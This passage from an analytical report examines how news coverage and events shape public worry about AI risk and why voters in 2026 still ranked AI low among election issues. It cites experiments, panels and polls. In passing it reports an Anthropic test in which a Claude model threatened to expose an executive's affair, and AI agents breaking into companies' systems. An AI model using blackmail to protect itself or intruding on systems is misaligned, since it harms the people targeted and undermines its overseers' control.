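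Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the news would differ between groups in subject but not in style or political slant.

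Participants then rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem (the "capability" question). Because this wording mixes two judgements, participants in the later studies also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how reading the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

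| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

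If the average answer on a five-point scale rises by 0.28, the shares of people who answer 2 or higher, 3 or higher, 4 or higher, and 5 rise by an average of 7 percentage points. This is because the rises in those four shares add up to the rise in the average answer, and 0.28 divided by four is 0.07.

That is about as large as the swings in YouGov's series on extinction, so news can plausibly move opinion that much. But the participants had just read five alarming items in a row, while most people get such news in smaller amounts, mixed with other stories, and answer a pollster days or weeks later. The experiments also measured judgements about what AI could do, which aren't quite the same as worry.

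Six of the seven figures for immediate harm are positive, although only one remained significant after the adjustment. They should be negative if the two worries competed. People who had just read about extinction seem, if anything, to have become slightly more willing to believe that AI could cause other kinds of harm.

The largest effect, and the only negative one, was in the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third study found a small rise. The two results are 0.53 points apart. Judging from the published p-values, the margin of error is about 0.3 points for each estimate and about 0.4 for the difference, so chance is not a very good explanation. Half of the participants in the second study were British, and each participant rated only one statement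 about immediate harms, while those in the third study rated all of them. Either difference might matter. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right, but their results don't rule out a small effect in some circumstances.

They also don't rule out competition for attention. Reading time and front-page space are limited, so stories about extinction could displace stories about deepfakes without changing how dangerous anyone thinks deepfakes are.

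The third study also supports the idea that fewer people worry about extinction than about misinformation because they don't expect extinction to happen. Participants rated existential harms as less likely than immediate harms in general, but about equal in impact.

The ratings for impact were oddly similar, since a disaster that threatens humanity ought to be far worse than, say, biased software. Perhaps participants gave high scores to anything serious, which left no room on a ten-point scale to rate one outcome as much worse.

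There is less experimental evidence on how news about deception affects worry. Hoes and Gilardi's article focuses on the headlines about existential risk, so it doesn't settle whether stories about immediate harms make extinction seem less important. In the British experiment by Wang and colleagues, labelling an article as written by ChatGPT made no measurable difference to readers' concern about misinformation. This result fits the prediction that one more example of AI content changes little, but it is a weak test because the label didn't reveal that anything in the article was false.

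### An audience at Harvard

Some people changed their minds about AI existential risk at a public event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

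The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change theirs. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the change. Respondents had only seven ranges to choose from, so the median could move up a whole range when just a few people crossed the boundary.

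This audience was not typical. Before the talk, its average estimate was about three times the 16% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although the researchers weren't told to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. The audience was also already more likely to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (93%, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll). It's unclear which way this distorts the result. People who already expect disaster have less room to become more worried, but people who choose to spend an evening hearing an argument may be unusually willing to accept it.

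Kestin and Soares had no control group. This matters less than it would with polls taken months apart, because little else can have happened to the audience in an hour. Still, a group that heard an equally long talk on another subject would have shown how much answers drift when people take the same survey twice. Some people may also have raised their estimates because they felt the speaker expected it, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the results exaggerate the change.

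Newcomers seemed to change their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimate afterwards and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. News might therefore have its largest effect on people who know least about AI risk. However, the organizers asked about familiarity only after the event. People who were surprised by the talk might have concluded that they had known little beforehand, and that alone could produce this pattern.

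### Human-like language and loss of control

News stories often describe AI systems as if they were people who think, decide or want things. Critics argue that such language misleads readers about what the systems can do, and it might also make loss of control easier to imagine. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this language changes opinions. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 Americans through Prolific and analyzed answers from the 815 who passed a reading test.

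Each participant read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each subject, the researchers prepared one version that described AI in human terms and one that avoided such terms as far as possible. For instance, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read articles about the dangers of AI.

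Before and after reading, participants said how far they agreed with three statements about humans losing control of AI.

| Reading material | People | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, other wording | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
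| Recommendation systems, other wording | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Agreement fell in every group, even among people who had just read about AI catastrophes. To avoid repeating questions, Hou and colleagues used three statements at the start and three different ones afterwards, and the later ones were harder to accept. One of the first three was that AI systems can influence people's opinions, which few people would dispute. One of the last three was that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. The fall therefore doesn't show that the articles reassured people, and only the differences between groups are informative.

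Human-like wording made almost no difference. Averaged over the two technologies, agreement fell by 0.52 points with human-like wording and by 0.55 without it. Hou and colleagues assessed this difference using a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The result was about seven times more probable if wording had no effect than if it had an effect of the size they considered plausible. But they had allowed for effects of half a point or more, so the result is mainly evidence against large effects. An effect of about a tenth of a point would be hard to detect. The evidence for language models alone was inconclusive.

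The subject of the articles mattered more than the wording. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points among people who had read about language models and by about 0.72 among those who had read about recommendation systems. The second group presumably pictured software that suggests films, which doesn't seem hard to switch off. If so, news may affect worry partly by changing which kind of AI people have in mind when they answer.

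The articles about dangers probably had an effect too, although Hou and colleagues classed their evidence on this as inconclusive. They tested whether agreement among people who read these articles had changed from its earlier level. The statements were harder the second time, so agreement was likely to fall somewhat even if the articles had no effect. It fell by about 0.2 points less in this group than in the two language-model groups. Judging from the published p-values, the margin of error on this gap is also nearly 0.2, so the effect is probably real but could be very small.

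A question about AI's overall impact on society is easier to interpret because it was the same both times. Among people who had read about dangers, the average answer became 0.40 points more negative on a five-point scale, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 10 percentage points in a poll. In the other four groups, answers became slightly more positive.

These articles covered several dangers. One described an Anthropic test in which a Claude model threatened to reveal an executive's affair, which is close to loss of control. Another reported warnings from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, including that AI could flood the internet with false information. The experiment therefore can't show which danger made readers more negative about AI.

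### Data centers and the country's future

Experiments show what people think minutes after reading something, while a panel, in which researchers question the same people more than once, can show what changes over months of ordinary life. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys had 1,241 respondents in common. Among them, opposition to new data centers in their area rose by 12.5 points, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Both changes are close to those in the full samples.

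Tracking how each person's own answer changed reduced the margin of error on the rise in opposition from about 4.9 percentage points to about 3.6. The center would have needed samples more than 80% larger to get the same precision by surveying new people each time.

Strong opposition to data centers rose from 31% to 44% between the two surveys. Total opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so the increase wasn't just one party reacting to the other. The share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first survey and 76% in the second, so people apparently hadn't heard more about AI in general.

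One explanation is that a data center is visible and local. Residents may hear about one at a town meeting, see it being built or fear that it will raise their electricity bills. Opinions about AI's impact on the whole country over ten years are much vaguer and combine many separate expectations. In the first survey, for example, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research. Someone can turn against data centers because of noise and still expect AI to help cure diseases.

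But Annenberg didn't report whether respondents lived near a planned data center, so national news or political campaigns could have caused much of the increase. Comparing places with and without announced projects would help separate these explanations.

Individual answers about AI's impact on the country were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two surveys. The correlation for answers about data centers was 0.55, so those answers didn't all shift by the same amount.

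The gap between the two correlations may exaggerate how much more settled people are about AI's impact on the country than about data centers. The correlation for AI's impact leaves out about 150 people, apparently because they were unsure at least once, and they probably had the least settled views. Almost nobody was unsure about data centers.

A correlation of 0.64 also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Some may have misread the question, or hesitated between two answers and picked a different one each time. A third survey would help separate these errors from real changes of mind. Errors should lower the correlation between the first and third surveys no more than between the first and second, but real changes accumulate over time and should lower it further.

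The panel suggests that specific opinions can change quickly while general expectations stay the same. In polls from autumn 2026, answers to a few broad questions about AI had barely moved since before the summer's break-ins. If opinions about loss of control change the way opinions about data centers did, worry about it could have risen without affecting those answers. But most people will never see an AI system escape control in their own area, so their worry may have stayed steady, like answers to the vague national question. Annenberg's panel can't settle this because it included no repeated question about loss of control or deepfakes, and it ended on July 19, before most of the summer's disclosures.

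### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Years of news might influence worry in ways that a single article can't, but testing this requires knowing how coverage has changed. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph and mark any hopes or concerns it expressed.

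Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009. Throughout the 30 years, optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years. Since the number of AI articles also grew, regular readers must have come across this fear much more often by 2016 than in the 1980s.

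They still didn't see it often, since Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in the whole period, fewer than eight a year. That count may be too high, because a paragraph was included if just one of its three readers thought it expressed the concern. When the researchers checked this rule for another concern, military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs didn't express it. The tripling is therefore based on small numbers and is best taken as a sign of clear growth, not as an exact figure.

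Fast and Horvitz tracked concerns including job losses, killer robots and AI that fails to meet expectations, but not misinformation or deception. Their study therefore can't show how coverage of misinformation compared with coverage of loss of control. Their list does suggest that loss of control was a familiar theme before deepfakes attracted much notice.

Fast and Horvitz had no regular polls to compare with the coverage, so they trained a computer program to recognize fear of losing control of AI in posts on the discussion site Reddit. They found a similar rise between 2010 and 2015, which suggests that the trend wasn't limited to one newspaper. But the match can't show that newspaper coverage made anyone more worried, because Reddit users often discuss articles they have just read, and both they and journalists may have been responding to the same films or warnings from famous people.

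Research on AI and public opinion has relied mostly on surveys. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies published since 2011. Nearly 60% used surveys, 12.4% used survey experiments and 3.2% (about eight studies) analyzed news media. They cite some evidence that negative or exaggerated portrayals of AI in popular media can increase concern about control, but such an association could also arise if worried people seek out alarming stories.

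A better test would be to count news stories about loss of control and about deepfakes every week, survey people about both worries at the same interval, and check whether changes in coverage come before changes in worry. Existing polls are too infrequent for this. In its series, YouGov has asked specifically about AI and extinction seven times. With so few readings, the correlation between coverage and worry would have to exceed about 0.75 to be unlikely to arise by chance. A year of weekly polls would lower that threshold to about 0.27, or somewhat more in practice, because opinion usually changes little from one week to the next.

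## Worry about AI compared with other political issues

Most people who think AI is likely to wipe out humanity still don't treat it as a leading political issue. In polls before the American midterm elections of November 2026, AI ranked far below the cost of living, and there is little sign that it rose in the rankings after the summer's break-ins and the September warnings. Voters did reject data centers in nearly every local ballot, but that issue has little to do with loss of control or deception.

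### Expecting extinction, choosing other issues

The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue.

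That leaves about 2% who both thought extinction likely and named AI. About 7% of the people who expected extinction gave AI priority, compared with 5% or 6% of everybody else. Chance and rounding could easily produce a gap that small, so expecting extinction apparently made people little or no more likely to rank AI highly. Of the roughly 180 people who named AI, about 120 didn't think extinction likely, so they presumably had jobs, electricity bills or some other problem in mind.

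People in the 25% may still care about AI. A woman who believes AI will probably end humanity one day may name the cost of living and health care as her top issues because she is behind on her rent and looking after a sick father. She would be in the 25% even if AI were her third choice.

AI ranked just as low in other forced-choice polls from that summer. In June, Echelon Insights (2026), an American polling company, asked voters to choose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of sixteen. AI was the biggest issue for 1% and the second-biggest for 3%, while 46% chose the cost of living first or second. In July, Puck (2026) published results for the same question, in which 2% chose AI first and 2% chose it second. AI tied with taxes, behind nine other issues.

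AI also ranked low when voters answered in their own words. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked them which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. The economy came up in 29% of answers, government ethics and reform in 9% and immigration in 7%. AI wasn't among the answers that reached 4%. In an April survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, and 93% expected inflation to be.

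Voters gave AI low priority even though many had heard a lot about it. Narrative Strategies (2026), an American communications firm, found in June that 48% of registered voters had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs. Yet in Puck's July results, 13% picked health care as their first or second choice, while 4% picked AI.

### Did AI's rank rise after September?

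The highest figure for AI as an election issue is 35%. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that this share of the 1,119 adults AP-NORC surveyed on October 8–12 counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. More counted the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%).

AP-NORC's respondents could choose many issues, so the difference between 4% in July and 35% in October doesn't show a surge of interest in AI. Those five figures alone add up to 337%, which means the average respondent named more than three issues. EconoTimes gives no earlier AP-NORC figure for AI, so the 35% could be a rise, a fall or no change.

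In AP-NORC's polls, AI's apparent importance depends on the issues listed with it. About eight in ten adults in the September survey wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and the same share of registered voters wanted the next Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). But the question about human control was one of a set on AI policy. When AI as a whole was listed with the economy and the war, far fewer people put it among the most important issues.

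YouGov described concerns about AI as "rising quickly" in September. Two weeks later, in The Economist/YouGov (2026) survey of 1,381 registered voters on October 2–5, inflation set a record as the top issue. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that it had already been the most important issue for four years. The record is less certain because the survey method changed during that time. According to YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US*, respondents in the weekly tracker now pick from a full list, whereas before June 2025 they first rated every issue and then chose among those they had rated equally. Still, news about AI evidently hadn't stopped people from worrying about prices.

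After the vote, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their choice. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent". If the September warnings had made AI the deciding issue for even 5% of voters, a result of 1% would be very unlikely, even in a sample of a few hundred. The poll could have missed a smaller rise.

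| Poll, 2026 | What respondents did | AI | Highest issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Named two top issues | 6% | – |
| Echelon Insights, June | Picked the country's two biggest issues | 4% | 46%: cost of living |
| Puck, July | Picked the country's two biggest issues | 4% | 45%: cost of living |
| Pew, July | Said in their own words what candidates should discuss | Under 4% | 29%: economy |
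| AP-NORC, October | Said which issues were among the most important in their vote | 35% | 85%: economy |
| Cygnal, November | Said what drove their vote | 1% | – |

Apart from AP-NORC's, all the figures for AI are 6% or lower, both before and after September. The questions differ too much to rule out a change of a few points, but AI clearly didn't become a leading issue.

### Data centers

Most of these polls list AI as a single issue, so they can't show whether the people who chose it were thinking of runaway systems, fake videos or their jobs. Gallup asked about one part of the issue, the construction of data centers. EconoTimes reports that in Gallup's October 1–19 survey, 30% of registered voters rated it extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy,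 healthcare and the war ranked highest.

In Gallup's survey, 64 voters gave data centers the top rating for every 100 who gave it to Iran. In AP-NORC's October survey, 55 people counted AI among the most important issues for every 100 who counted the war. The samples and scales differ, but relative to the war, data centers alone seem to have mattered about as much as AI as a whole. EconoTimes gives no figure from either poll for loss of control or misinformation as an election issue, so their ranking is unknown.

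*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten Americans already opposed having a data center built locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Over the year, the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment rose from 41% to 53%, according to another AP-NORC poll reported in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026). Democrats accounted for much of that increase.

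On election day, opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local contests. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions.

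These votes are compatible with Cygnal's 1%. A ballot measure asks voters about a single issue, much as a rating question does, so they didn't have to choose between data centers and grocery prices. The places that held such votes probably also had local disputes about construction, which makes them a poor guide to the whole country.

Few of the objections Mills describes are about AI escaping control or spreading falsehoods. People mentioned electricity bills, water and the environment, and some in Buchanan's focus groups wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters who felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". They were talking about control over their own lives, and could feel the same way even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted.

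### Why worry doesn't become priority

Competition from other problems is one explanation for AI's low ranking, but not a complete one. Feiner's *AI backlash is coming for elections* attributes this explanation to Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, and it fits the polls that make people choose between issues. If competition were the only cause, AI should do about as well as other issues when people can name as many as they like. AP-NORC's October survey let them do so, and AI was still 29 points behind the war and 50 behind the economy.

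Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. As evidence, they point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Strong feelings about data centers also fit this argument, since people can see the building sites.

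Distance in time probably can't explain everything, however. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, about four in ten of those who expected extinction from AI within 50 years expected it within 10. If the same proportion held in The Argument's poll, about 11% of all voters would expect extinction within a decade. Only 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. Even if all of them were in that 11%, more than four fifths of the group would have ranked two other issues higher. This calculation is rough, because the surveys used different questions and are three years apart, but it suggests that many people who expect a disaster fairly soon still don't give it priority.

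Some people who say AI is likely to cause human extinction may not hold that belief firmly. A voter who has never thought about extinction can answer "likely" because the idea sounds plausible or because she dislikes AI, then forget about it by the next question. That would explain why those who expected extinction ranked AI hardly any higher than other people did. In Annenberg's panel, people's answers about AI's effect on the country were modestly stable, which is also consistent with loosely held opinions. But a low ranking doesn't prove that a belief is weak, since people with firm beliefs may still rank immediate concerns, such as paying rent, higher.

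Distrust of politicians is another possible reason. In March, Smith (2026) reported in *Poll* on an NBC News survey in which 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. Voters didn't trust either party to deal with AI. By contrast, EconoTimes cites a September poll by the health research organization KFF in which 42% of voters trusted Democrats to handle health care costs and 22% trusted Republicans, so nearly two thirds trusted one of the parties on that issue. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI has no reason to let it decide her vote, even if it worries her a lot.

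This could account for Cygnal's 1%, but not for the results from Echelon Insights and Puck. Their question was about the biggest issues facing the country and didn't mention voting or parties. AI still got only 4%. Political corruption came second in both polls, at 29% and 30%, although presumably few of the people who chose it had much faith in either party to end it.

Voters also readily name corruption in Washington, though most can do little about it, which counts against the idea that people leave AI out because they feel powerless. People also seem to think that something can be done about AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, according to EconoTimes. But agreeing with a pollster takes no effort and doesn't require much hope that the standards will work. The local votes against data centers fit the powerlessness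 explanation better, because residents had a direct way to stop construction and used it. But data centers are also close and visible, so the votes support Jain's explanation equally well.

Of these explanations, competition from more pressing issues has the best support, and loosely held beliefs probably account for much of the rest. The simplest way to find out more would be to ask the 25% directly. Puck did something similar in July when it asked everyone who chose political corruption as an issue to describe in their own words what kind they meant. Pollsters could ask people who expect extinction when they expect it, how sure they are and whether they think any politician could prevent it. Repeating the extinction question a few weeks later would show how many had changed their answer.

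### Would a crisis change this?

AI's low rank may be a poor predictor of how voters would react to a disaster. Jain compares AI with *Roe v. Wade*, which protected abortion rights across the United States until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but he thinks they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make voters give AI more weight.

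In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems and industry leaders called for a slowdown, yet AI decided hardly any votes two months later. Alarming news about AI is therefore not enough to make it a leading issue, at least when voters are also worried about prices and a war. But this is only a partial test, because the break-ins did no obvious harm to most people. There has not yet been an AI crisis on the scale of the end of *Roe*, which changed what many women could legally do.

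Concern about a problem can rise noticeably within three months when it affects people directly, as happened with fuel prices. Every month, Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned fuel or oil prices in January and February, but 2% did in March and 4% in May, presumably because the war with Iran had made filling a tank more expensive. Even 4% is a small share for a cost that most households pay, so an AI incident could affect a great many people and still be mentioned far less often than the economy when people answer an open-ended question.

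A rise in priority might not last, either. By July, the share of voters choosing fuel prices was back at 2%. In both the June and July polls by Echelon Insights and Puck, only 2% of voters chose abortion as one of the country's two biggest issues, four years after the ruling that Jain uses as his example.

It is hard to predict what voters would want after an AI crisis. The Argument's poll found that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) if AI caused some of the widespread problems people fear. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor-in-chief, doubted that such answers mean much yet, because respondents might have been imagining payments of $15,000 or $50,000 each. Jain thought it was too soon to know the political consequences.

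Politicians may respond before AI becomes a top issue nationally. Mamo noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania became more skeptical of data centers as election day approached. He took this as a sign of public resistance, though he hadn't seen the governors' private polling. When Cygnal's survey asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters who had barely considered AI when choosing a candidate still put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.
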